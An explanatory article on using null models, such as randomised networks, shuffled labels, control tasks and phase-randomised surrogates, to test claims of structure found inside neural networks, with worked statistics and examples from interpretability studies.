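# Null models for testing claimed structure inside neural networks

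## What is a null model, and why does a claim of structure need one?

A null model is a randomised version of a system that keeps some of its properties but lacks the structure that someone claims to have found. For a neural network, it can be a scrambled copy of the network itself, the numbers it computes, or its input data. A researcher runs the same analysis on the real network and on many scrambled copies. If the copies give much the same result, the result is no evidence of the structure. The idea dates back to at least 1935, when Ronald Fisher described a test that shuffles the labels on experimental data and recomputes the result. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, has adopted it only in places.

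### A dead salmon and an untrained network

The best-known demonstration of what can go wrong comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. For each voxel (a small cube of the scanned volume), they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels showed a "significant" difference at a standard threshold of p < 0.001, and several of them formed a cluster inside the brain cavity.

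At a threshold of 0.001, one test in a thousand passes by chance, so 8,064 independent tests would give about eight false positives in any dead fish. These tests were not independent, because preprocessing had blurred neighbouring voxels together. False positives therefore tended to form clumps, which look like brain regions. Once the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25. Every major software package already offered this correction, but researchers often skipped it. In a later article, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 relevant studies in the 2008 volume of the journal *NeuroImage* and found that 67 had not used it.

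A network's weights are the numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterward. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input using those weights. The network computes in layers, each of which works on the previous layer's output. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this list. Each layer includes attention heads, which move information from one token position to another.

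Researchers looking for structure in a neural network have many activations to search. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines one residual-stream vector for each layer at each token position. The base version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. A 20-token sentence therefore yields about 184,000 activations in the residual stream alone, compared with 130,000 voxels in a typical brain scan.

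Two tools for working with activations come up often. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to see whether a weighted sum of them predicts some property of the input. Ablation means overwriting an activation, for instance with zero, and measuring how the output changes.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through an untrained BERT with random weights. They averaged each layer's activations over the tokens and extracted the principal components, the directions along which the averages vary most. They then correlated each component with the review's sentiment (positive or negative), and some correlations reached p < 0.05. A probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy.

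These two results are misleading for different reasons. The correlations repeat the error in the salmon study. Méloux and colleagues deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests and do not expect the correlations to survive it. A grid of 12 layers by 20 components, for example, would contain 240 tests and produce about 12 significant results at the 0.05 level by chance. The probe's accuracy, however, need not be due to chance. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so "wonderful" and "dreadful" still leave different traces in the activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The probe is then using real information in the activations, but its accuracy doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

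### What researchers claim to find

Five kinds of claim about the inside of networks come up again and again. A module is a group of units that connect more strongly with one another than with the rest of the network. A phase is a stretch of training with a character of its own, which a fairly sudden change separates from the next stretch. A block is a run of neighbouring layers that do similar work, with a boundary where the work changes. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation graph that, on the researcher's account, carries out one task. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept a person can recognise. (The definitions of circuit and feature follow *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey.)

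The standard example of a phase is the formation of induction heads, attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) recounts that they appear during training at the same time as the model's ability to learn from its prompt rises sharply.

Claims like these need a null model because the methods behind them almost always find something. An algorithm that sorts units into groups will also sort random units into groups, and one that keeps the most important connections always returns a subgraph. A sensible-looking output is therefore weak evidence of structure. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a paper on studying networks through their training, notes that two popular methods give plausible interpretations even of untrained networks. These are saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output, and sparse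 autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

Méloux and colleagues reasonably exempt exploratory work from their proposals, since its purpose is to generate hypotheses. The exemption should presumably end once someone reports the hypothesis as a finding. The effort involved is a weak excuse for omitting a null model, because a network is far easier to randomise than a brain. Several of the null models they list need no retraining and at most one pass through the network.

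### The test, step by step

1. Choose a test statistic, a single number that measures how strongly the claimed structure appears. For a probe this can be its accuracy on examples it was not trained on. For a circuit it can be faithfulness, that is, how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when the researcher ablates everything else.
2. Choose a null model and draw B surrogates from it, each with its own independent randomisation.
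3. Run the same analysis on every surrogate, including each step that fits, searches or selects. If the researcher tried a thousand subgraphs of the real network and kept the best, each surrogate gets a thousand tries as well.
4. Compare the observed value with the B values from the surrogates, which together form the null distribution.

The comparison gives the Monte Carlo p-value:

p = (1 + number of null values at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

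A p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the real network's value comes from the same distribution as the surrogates' values.

The formula adds 1 because, under that assumption, the real network is one more draw. There are then B + 1 draws in all, and the real network's value is equally likely to take any rank among them, from largest to smallest. The chance that it ranks first is 1/(B + 1), the chance that it ranks first or second is 2/(B + 1), and so on. The 1 in the numerator counts the observed value itself, so the formula gives that value's rank divided by the number of values. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics*, a paper on finding clusters in space, defines the p-value this way.

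Many analysts leave the 1 out and use b/B as the p-value. Phipson and Smyth (2010) calculated the resulting error rate in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. Under the null hypothesis, b/B takes each of the values 0, 1/B, 2/B, ..., 1 with the same probability, 1/(B + 1). The chance that it falls at or below a threshold α is therefore (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. For B = 20 and α = 0.05, that is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the intended rate. The problem is worse in large searches. With 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles for each, about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple tests can remove them, because zero is below every threshold.

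Because of the added 1, p can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1). If none of 20 surrogates reaches the observed value, p = 1/21, about 0.048. If none of 100 does, p = 1/101, about 0.0099. If three of the 100 reach it, p = 4/101, about 0.040. The test's stated error rate holds for any B, so a small number of surrogates doesn't invalidate the test, but it does make it harder to pass. With B = 20, p falls below 0.05 only if no surrogate reaches the observed value.

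A p-value from few surrogates also depends on which ones were drawn. With B = 100 and a true p-value of 0.05, the standard error is about 0.02, so one run could easily give 0.03 and a rerun 0.07. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a protein-structure paper that uses the same formula, calculates that reducing this error to a tenth of the p-value takes about 1,900 draws.

### Reading the result

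Because of the floor, researchers often also report a z-score, which is the observed value minus the mean of the null values, divided by their standard deviation. If a probe reaches 82% accuracy on a trained network, and probes on randomised copies average 70% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the z-score is 3. Turning a z-score into a very small p-value assumes that the null follows a normal distribution far into its tail, and 100 draws provide almost no evidence about whether it does.

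A z-score also does not measure how important a result is. If the randomised copies in the example had a standard deviation of half a point, a trained accuracy of 71.5% would give the same z of 3, but the gain over the null would be 1.5 percentage points instead of 12. That gain is the effect size here, and it should be reported alongside the p-value. One of the American Statistical Association's six principles on p-values, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), is that significance does not measure the size of an effect.

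A false positive is a rejection of a true null hypothesis. The threshold α caps how often that happens in the long run. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the structure is there, and it grows with the number of surrogates, the amount of data and the strength of the structure.

The cap applies to a single test. Twenty independent tests at 0.05 have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. This is the multiple-comparisons problem behind the salmon result. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below α. Bennett and colleagues call it too strict for brain scans, where neighbouring voxels have similar signals. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

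Correcting for multiple tests increases the number of surrogates needed, because n surrogates cannot give a p-value below 1/(n + 1). BERT's base version has 144 attention heads, so a researcher who tests each one at a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/144 needs at least 2,879 surrogates before any head can pass. It usually takes less computation to treat the search as one test, comparing the largest value over all 144 heads in the real network with the largest value in each surrogate.

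### Better than guessing, or better than a network without the mechanism

"Better than chance" can mean better than coin-flipping or better than an untrained network. For a probe that sorts reviews into positive and negative, chance often means the 50% accuracy expected from coin-flipping. The random BERT can beat that with no learned mechanism, so a claim that training produced something requires a comparison with untrained networks of the same architecture.

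Méloux and colleagues regard the failures that remain after this switch as the harder cases, where an effect is large compared with guessing but small or absent compared with a randomised network. Sentiment probes on pretrained BERT, for example, beat guessing at every layer but did not differ significantly from probes on 100 re-randomised networks. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not help here, because the accuracy above 50% is not due to chance.

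### What a rejection establishes

A small p-value means that the observed value would be unusual if every assumption used to compute it were true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the p-value tests all these assumptions together, so a small one does not show which of them is false. For a network, the assumption most likely to fail is that the surrogates differ from the real network only in lacking the claimed structure. Training changes many things, including the sizes of the weights. If the surrogates' weights differ in size from the real network's, and the statistic is sensitive to size, the test can reject the null even if the network has no module or circuit.

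A p-value of 0.01 also doesn't mean there is a 1% chance that the structure is absent, because the calculation assumes that it is absent. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such misreadings in every group, including statisticians. They also list the common belief that rejecting a null hypothesis confirms the theory that led to the test, an error that matters even more for interpretability.

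A toy system from Méloux and colleagues shows that a circuit can beat a null model without being the only mechanism. The system copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Setting B to 0 leaves the output equal to X, so A alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, and by the same reasoning so is B. With both nodes at 0, the output is always 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1. Either circuit would therefore do well against a null model with no working pathway, and a researcher who had found only one could report it as *the* mechanism with a very low p-value. Exposing the error takes a further intervention, such as forcing A to 1. The output is then 1 whatever the input, which the circuit made of B alone does not predict.

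Failing to reject the null is even weaker evidence. With 20 surrogates, a single one that matches the real network raises p to 2/21, about 0.095, and a real but modest structure could easily produce that result. Greenland and colleagues recommend looking at the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. If that range includes large effects, the experiment was too small to determine whether the structure exists.

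## What should a null model keep, and what should it destroy?

A comparison with a null model tests only for the structure that the null model destroys. Suppose a probe predicts sentiment better than probes trained on shuffled labels. Shuffling destroys only the pairing of labels with inputs, so the result shows that the activations carry information about sentiment. It doesn't show that training put the information there, because all the probes read the same trained network.

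A good null model destroys the claimed structure and as little else as possible. In particular, it keeps properties that could provide a mundane explanation for the result. If the real network beats surrogates that share such a property, that property alone can't explain the result. But it remains a possible explanation if the surrogates lost it along with the claimed structure.

### Two ways to keep a property

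*Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo method for Hypothesis Testing* (Theiler and Prichard, 1996) compares two ways of making surrogates. One of its examples tests whether data follow a normal distribution of unknown mean and variance.

A typical realisation comes from a fitted model. The analyst estimates the mean and standard deviation of the data, then draws new numbers from the normal distribution with those values. By chance, each surrogate's own mean and standard deviation differ a little from the data's. A constrained realisation removes that difference by shifting and rescaling each draw:

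x′ = m + (x − m_k) · s / s_k

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the data, and m_k and s_k are those of the k-th draw.

The choice matters when the test statistic depends on the property in question. Theiler and Prichard tested data for normality using their average fourth power, which rises steeply with spread. With typical realisations, chance variation in spread made the null distribution so wide that the test almost never rejected a true null hypothesis, when it should have done so 5% of the time. It also often missed data that weren't normal. With constrained realisations, the same statistic had the intended 5% false-positive rate and much more power. However, constrained surrogates vary too little to provide error bars for an estimate.

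Shuffling and phase randomisation are both constrained methods, because shuffling keeps exactly the original values and phase randomisation keeps the power spectrum of a time series. For a network, shuffling a layer's existing weights gives a constrained realisation, while redrawing them from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives a typical one. In a large layer, the two hardly differ in mean or variance. A 768-by-768 matrix has about 590,000 weights, so the standard deviation of a fresh draw is usually within about 0.1% of its target. The main advantage of shuffling is that it also keeps the shape of the distribution, including any very large weights that a normal distribution would almost never produce.

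### When the p-value is exact

The rank argument behind the Monte Carlo p-value holds if the real network and its surrogates are exchangeable, which means that swapping the real network with any surrogate leaves the joint probability of the whole set unchanged. The surrogates don't have to be independent, so they can resemble one another.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a way to get exchangeable copies of a trained network without retraining it. They wanted to know whether two language models came from independent random initialisations or whether, say, one was a fine-tuned copy of the other. Their method uses the hidden units in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token position separately. The order of these units is arbitrary. Renumbering them, and moving their incoming and outgoing weights accordingly, doesn't change what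 the network computes. The argument runs as follows:

1. Random initialisation treats all the hidden units alike, so a renumbered starting network is as probable as the original.
2. Standard training methods also treat them alike, so training the renumbered starting network produces a renumbered version of the same trained network.
3. A renumbered copy of the trained model is therefore as probable an outcome of training as the model itself.

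The test measures how similar model A's weights are to model B's, then repeats the measurement with many copies of A whose units have been renumbered. If the models are independent, A's original numbering has no special relation to B. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, unit 17 in A still resembles unit 17 in B, and renumbering breaks the match. Among 210 pairs from 21 models, the tests gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs.

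Step 2 can fail, for example if the learning rate depends on a unit's position in the list. Anyone can also evade the test by renumbering B's units after fine-tuning. The null model keeps everything the network computes and destroys only the numbering, so it can't test a claim about modules, which don't depend on how the units are numbered.

Re-randomised networks come with no such guarantee. A trained network is fully exchangeable with freshly initialised ones only if training did nothing to the weights, which everyone knows is false before the test begins. The workable null hypothesis is only that the chosen statistic has the same distribution in both kinds of network, although the weights differ. Schreiber and Schmitz argue in *Constrained Randomisation of Time Series for Hypothesis Testing* that a test is most meaningful when people would believe its null hypothesis without evidence against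 it.

### A catalogue of null models

The table lists the main options for networks, several of which come from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Embeddings are the vectors a language model looks up for its tokens before the first layer. "Block" here can also mean a single layer.

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reinitialisation | Architecture and inputs | Everything training did, including changes in weight size | Does training contribute anything? |
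| Weights redrawn with matched mean and variance | Average and spread of each layer's weights | Their arrangement and the shape of their distribution | Is the overall size of the weights enough? |
| Weights shuffled within layers | The exact set of weights in each layer | Which connection has which weight | Does the arrangement matter? |
| One block reinitialised | All the other blocks | What that block learned | Does the result depend on this block? |
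| Embeddings kept, the rest randomised | Information in the tokens | What the later layers learned | Do the layers add to what the tokens carry? |
| Random rotation of activations | Distances and angles between activation vectors | Their alignment with individual neurons | Are these particular neurons special? |
| Shuffled labels | Network, activations and label frequencies | The link between inputs and labels | Could the probe do this by overfitting? |
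| Partly trained checkpoint | Architecture, seed and early learning | Later learning | Did the structure appear after this point? |
| Other training seeds | Architecture, data and training method | Whatever is peculiar to one run | Is the structure peculiar to this network? |

Full reinitialisation is the bluntest of these, but it can still show whether a score depends on pretraining. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies it to networks that process brain recordings, using a score on which guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On one task, a pretrained model called BIOT scored 0.836, and a copy with random weights scored 0.835. On another, a pretrained model called REVE scored 0.767, and its random copies scored 0.574. Pretraining therefore seems to have contributed much to REVE's score but little to BIOT's, though the BIOT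 result is less certain because it rests on a single random copy.

In a sparse network, many possible connections are missing, so a shuffle can either keep the wiring or destroy it. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (2026) shuffles only the nonzero weights among their existing positions, which keeps the wiring and changes only the connection strengths. Shuffling every entry in the weight matrix would also move the zeros, destroying both the wiring and the arrangement of strengths. The choice between these shuffles matters when the claim is about clusters of units.

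Reinitialising one block gives the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, so their output may deteriorate even if the block had nothing to do with the claimed mechanism. Measuring the statistic at the block's own output avoids this problem.

Successive checkpoints from one training run aren't independent draws, so a hundred of them can't replace a hundred surrogates. When the surrogates are networks trained from other seeds, failing to reject the null can be a good result. If five separately trained networks all have the same module, the module isn't peculiar to one run, but it may well be a reliable product of training.

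### Three probing experiments

Méloux and colleagues compared probes on trained networks with probes on 100 randomised networks. They ran three experiments, which differ in how much of the answer can be predicted from the words alone.

The sentiment probes were linear, with one for each layer, and used activations averaged over each of 1,000 film-review sentences. They beat guessing but not the 100 randomised BERTs at a threshold of 0.05, which means that at least five of the random networks did as well as the trained one at every layer. The trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers, so BERT may have learned something about sentiment that the experiment was too weak to confirm.

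The second experiment tested for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The probes read individual tokens from 500 sentences, again with 100 reinitialised networks for comparison. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers significantly beat the null. Even there, the margin over the null was much smaller than the margin over always choosing the most common tag. Méloux and colleagues caution that the other layers also contain this information. Much of it is available in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so the quantity of interest is how much the trained network adds.

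The third experiment kept the embeddings and randomised only the transformer blocks. The team gave place names to Pythia-160m, a small language model, and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude. They measured R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe predicts. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. With random blocks, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. R² was higher in the final trained layers than in the random ones, with a z-score of about 25.

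Méloux and colleagues describe the gain as slight, even though that z-score looks very large. Part of the gain may not reflect new learning about geography. A trained network that only copied its embeddings to the last layer would keep an R² of 0.45 and beat the random blocks by 0.07. Showing that the layers add spatial information requires the trained network to beat its own embeddings as well as the random blocks.

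### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed because it has learned the task itself, using the activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a null for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random part-of-speech tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Grammatical information doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to memorise each word's tag.

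Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes had nearly equal accuracy on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising.

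An ordinary label shuffle would have missed this, because it also breaks the link between a word and its tag. With nothing consistent to memorise, a probe should do no better than the label frequencies allow. For example, *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs in artificial tasks. On parity (whether a running count is odd or even), control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes were almost perfect. Such a result rules out overfitting to noise but not memorisation of words.

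Hewitt and Liang's control tasks assume that accuracy on random labels reflects only what the probe learns, since the representation can't contain those labels. Later work disputed this. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other experiments suggested that it learned the least by itself. A representation that makes word identity easy to read also makes random tags easy to learn, so control accuracy depends on both the probe and the representation, and selectivity can't cleanly separate them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by how short an encoding of the labels it allows, and memorising labels makes that encoding longer.

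### Why one null is often not enough

A finding may face more than one objection, and each objection can need its own null. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, returned to the place-name data with a larger model, Llama-2-7B, whose probes reached an R² of about 0.88 on coordinates. To test how much of that came from simple word associations, he used static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in text. These embeddings alone reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59.

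Barenholtz then fitted a linear map from the static vectors to Llama's activations, subtracted its predictions from the activations, and trained new probes on the remainder. R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. This suggests the probes had relied heavily on information that the static vectors also contain, but two other explanations are possible.

Removing so much of the activations might hurt any probe, whatever the removed part contained. The variance-matched null tests this by removing random directions that account for the same share of the variance. The fitting procedure itself might also lower performance. The shuffled-item null tests that by repeating the whole procedure with each static vector assigned to the wrong place. Performance hardly changed under either null, so neither explanation holds. These nulls don't identify the shared information, so Barenholtz also removed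 everything predictable from a place's country. R² fell to almost zero, which means the probes had mostly been sorting places by country.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two nulls to test whether pushing activations along a particular direction changes a model's output. The first refits the direction to shuffled labels, to see whether the fitting procedure alone produces the effect. The second uses a random direction with the same covariance as the activations, to see whether any typical direction would also produce it.

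*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer when patched in. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. Two controls test for this. The first gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by more than 0.26 on average on a scale from 0.5 to 1, so they were using more than position.

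### Destroying too much and keeping too much

A null that destroys too much makes trivial structure look remarkable. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, used an AI system to test 141 hypotheses about networks trained on gene activity. One was that the networks arrange genes in loops. The weakest null shuffled each feature independently across genes, and the real arrangement had significantly more loop structure than the shuffled ones in at least 11 of 12 layers in every tissue. But this shuffle destroys every correlation between features, so the result is weak evidence for loops in particular. It shows that the features are related somehow, which is true of almost any trained network.

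A stricter null rewired the graph that joins each gene to its nearest neighbours, keeping each gene's number of connections. None of 24 tests was then significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours. That doesn't follow, because rewiring destroys this information, so if the loops depended on it, the real graph should have had more loops than the rewired ones. More likely, random rewiring creates plenty of loops of its own, so the loop count can't be used to tell the real arrangement from a random one with the same number of connections per gene.

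If a null model keeps too much of the network's structure, the test can't detect the effect. For example, rotating a linear probe's weights along with the activations leaves its output unchanged. Every randomly rotated surrogate therefore matches the real network's probe accuracy, and p equals 1 however much the network has learned. The same null is sensible for testing a claim that individual neurons stand for individual concepts, because rotation mixes the neurons together.

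In real cases, it is harder to judge what a null should keep. Kendiukhov found that a distance measure in the neural network improved the score for identifying which genes regulate which by 0.017. When the null shuffled labels only among gene pairs with similar levels of joint activity, the gain fell to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of three tissues. Joint activity is an obvious rival explanation, so it makes sense for the null to preserve it. But genes may be active together because one regulates the other, in which case this null would also remove part of the real effect.

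The strictest null isn't necessarily the best one. About 27 of Kendiukhov's hypotheses passed their primary null, but fewer than 15 passed an audit that required them to beat the highest threshold set by any null. A claim that fails such an audit may be false, or one of the nulls may contain the structure being tested.

### Random networks have structure too

Every comparison with a random network is open to the objection that such a network still has structure, as the untrained BERT showed. It sometimes preserves its input better than a trained one. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) studied image-recognition networks and measured how much of a layer's input a linear decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output. They randomised one layer at a time and gave it the same inputs as the trained layer. In 10 of 13 models,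 the random layers preserved more on average, although in three of those the difference was below 0.01, which is within the method's margin of error.

A small difference can also hide large changes in opposite directions. Spiridonov and colleagues copied one trained property at a time onto random weights. In ResNet50, copying the directions that a trained layer's weights pick out raised R² by 0.035. Copying how strongly the weights stretch those directions lowered it by 0.021, and copying how often each unit is active lowered it by 0.022. The trained and fully random layers differed by only 0.003, so anyone who compared just those two would have concluded that training made almost no difference.

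Untrained transformers also have biases that depend on their random seed. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to untrained models and recorded the token each model ranked most likely to come next. One untrained GPT-2 model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token for about 10% of inputs, out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. With a different seed, the most common prediction was a different token, and traces of these biases survived training well enough to identify a model's seed. A single random network is therefore a poor null, because its particular biases could be mistaken for a general property of random networks.

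Random networks can still serve as null models despite this objection, because a surrogate only has to lack the claimed structure. Random layers pass on their input, and a probing study needs to rule that out as the explanation for its result. The objection does limit what we can conclude when trained and random layers score the same. A trained layer may discard irrelevant input and sharpen what it needs, yet score no better than a random layer that discards less. Méloux and colleagues suggest looking at a property that no linear probe can read from the tokens, such as whether a sentence contains an odd or even number of negations. That property depends on combining words and not just on which words are there, so a random network has much less of the answer to pass on.

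## How do phase-randomised and other constrained surrogates work?

Some measurements of a network form an ordered series, such as the loss at each training step, the activation at each token of a text, or the vector at each layer for a given input. Neighbouring values in such a series are usually similar, and this smoothness alone can look like structure. For example, a slowly wandering series has long stretches of high and low values, with apparent boundaries between them. Shuffling the series destroys both the smoothness and any real boundaries, so comparing the original with shuffled copies can't show whether the apparent boundaries are real or just a result of smoothness. Researchers who study chaos and brain signals faced this problem decades ago and developed surrogates that keep the smoothness and randomise the rest.

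### The Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform expresses a series of N values exactly as a sum of waves. Wave k completes k full cycles over the length of the series, and has an amplitude (its height) and a phase (where in its cycle it starts).

The squared amplitudes form the power spectrum. A slowly varying series has most of its power in waves with few cycles. The autocorrelation at lag τ is the correlation between the series and a copy of itself shifted by τ places. The power spectrum determines the autocorrelation (the Wiener-Khinchin theorem), so two series with the same amplitudes are equally smooth, whatever their phases. The phases determine how the waves line up. A sudden jump, for instance, needs many waves that all change steeply at the same place.

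### The algorithms

The simplest surrogate is a random shuffle of the values. Its null hypothesis is that the values are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Almost any ordered measurement of a network will fail this test, because neighbouring values are related.

Phase randomisation keeps the amplitudes and changes the phases. The method has four steps, as Prichard and Theiler (1994) describe in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*:

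1. Take the Fourier transform of the series.
2. Add an independent random angle between 0° and 360° to the phase of each wave.
3. The transform of a real series lists each wave twice, at a positive and a negative frequency. Give the negative frequency the opposite angle, so that the surrogate consists of real numbers.
4. Add the waves back together.

The null hypothesis is that a stationary linear Gaussian process produced the series. In such a process, each value is a weighted sum of earlier values and normally distributed random shocks, and the weights never change. The mean, variance and autocorrelation describe the process completely, so a surrogate that shares them should be indistinguishable from the data. If the process also repeats with period N, its phases are independent and uniformly random, so the data and surrogates are exchangeable and the p-value is exact. For an ordinary stretch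 of data, the p-value is approximate.

Fitting a linear model and running it to produce new series gives typical realisations instead of constrained ones. Theiler and Prichard tested 512 points from a noisy chaotic system and detected the nonlinearity with phase-randomised surrogates but not with typical realisations. The Fourier spectrum is badly overfitted as a model of the process, with about N/2 parameters for N points, but this does no harm in a hypothesis test.

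Few real series have normally distributed values. The amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform (AAFT), which Theiler and colleagues proposed in 1992, allows for this. Its null hypothesis is a stationary linear Gaussian process observed through a fixed transformation that preserves the order of the values, such as taking exponentials.

1. Draw N normal random numbers and arrange them in the same rank order as the data, with the largest number where the data have their largest value.
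2. Phase-randomise this new series.
3. Arrange the original data values in the rank order of the result.

The surrogate contains exactly the original values, but its spectrum is too flat. The ranking only estimates the true rescaling, and the errors act like added white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. Schreiber and Schmitz (1996), in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, ran 300 tests on strongly correlated series of 2,048 points for which the null hypothesis was true. With 19 AAFT surrogates per test, 66% of the tests rejected it, when only 5% should have.

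Their remedy was the iterated version, IAAFT:

1. Shuffle the data.
2. Take the Fourier transform of the shuffled series, replace its amplitudes with those of the data, keep its phases and transform back. The spectrum is now right, but the values are wrong.
3. Replace the values, rank by rank, with the original data values. The values are now right, but the spectrum is slightly off.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the order stops changing.

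In the same experiment, the false-positive rate reached the intended 5% after about seven iterations.

Schreiber (1998), in *Constrained randomization of time series data*, dispensed with the Fourier transform and treated the problem as a search through possible orderings:

1. Write the properties to keep as a cost, such as the largest difference in autocorrelation between surrogate and data at any lag.
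2. Start from a random shuffle.
3. Pick two values at random and swap them. Accept the swap if the cost falls. If the cost rises by ΔE, accept it with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is a number called the temperature.
4. Lower T slowly until the cost is small enough.

Simulated annealing accepts some swaps that increase the error early on, which keeps the search from getting stuck in a poor ordering. In a comparison on series of 1,000 points, the remaining error in the autocorrelation was 0.08 for AAFT and 0.03 for IAAFT. Annealing reduced it to 0.0055 in two minutes and 0.0003 in ten hours on a 1990s workstation.

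| Surrogate | Keeps | Null hypothesis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | The values | Independent draws from one distribution | Rejects for any smoothness |
| Phase randomisation | Mean, variance and autocorrelation | Stationary linear Gaussian process | Rejects for non-normal values |
| AAFT | The values, and roughly the autocorrelation | The same process after an order-preserving rescaling | Spectrum too flat |
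| IAAFT | The values, and closely the autocorrelation | The same as for AAFT | Phases can become correlated |
| Annealed | The values and any chosen properties | Those properties describe the series completely | Slow |

### A worked example

The series 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 2 rises slowly and falls fast. If it is treated as a loop, with the last value leading back to the first, its six steps are +1, +1, +1, +1, −2 and −2. A linear Gaussian process has the same statistics forwards and backwards, so this asymmetry could be evidence against the null hypothesis. The sum of the cubed steps measures the asymmetry. It is 4 − 16 = −12 for this series and +12 for the reversed series.

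The Fourier transform gives the mean and two waves:

x_n = 2 + 1.73 cos(60°n + 150°) + 0.58 cos(120°n + 210°), for n = 0, 1, ..., 5

A third wave, which alternates between up and down, has zero amplitude in this series. Suppose the random draw changes both phases to 30°. The formula then gives the surrogate 4, 1.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3.5. Its mean (2), variance, and lag-one autocorrelation around the loop (0.4) are unchanged. Its cubed steps sum to −8.25, so it is less asymmetric than the data.

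Normally the analyst would draw many more surrogates, but this case is simple enough to solve exactly. Across all possible phases, the statistic equals 13.5 cos u + 1.5 cos v, where u and v are independent random angles, so about 13.7% of surrogates score −12 or lower. With many surrogates, the one-sided p-value is about 0.14, and the test does not reject the null hypothesis even though the series looks lopsided.

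A longer recording helps only if it adds waves. Recording a hundred identical loops wouldn't change the p-value, because the series would still contain only two waves and therefore only two phases to randomise.

### Where the surrogates go wrong

The Fourier transform treats every series as a loop. If the first and last values differ, the loop contains a jump, and phase randomisation spreads the power of that jump over the whole surrogate as extra roughness. Schreiber found that in one smooth series of 160 points, this lowered the lag-one autocorrelation from 0.92 to 0.85 and doubled the power of the step-to-step changes. The surrogates were harder to predict than the data for reasons unrelated to the null hypothesis. The usual remedy is to trim the series until its ends match. In their review *Surrogate time series*, Schreiber and Schmitz corrected a worse case by keeping 1,350 of 1,500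 points.

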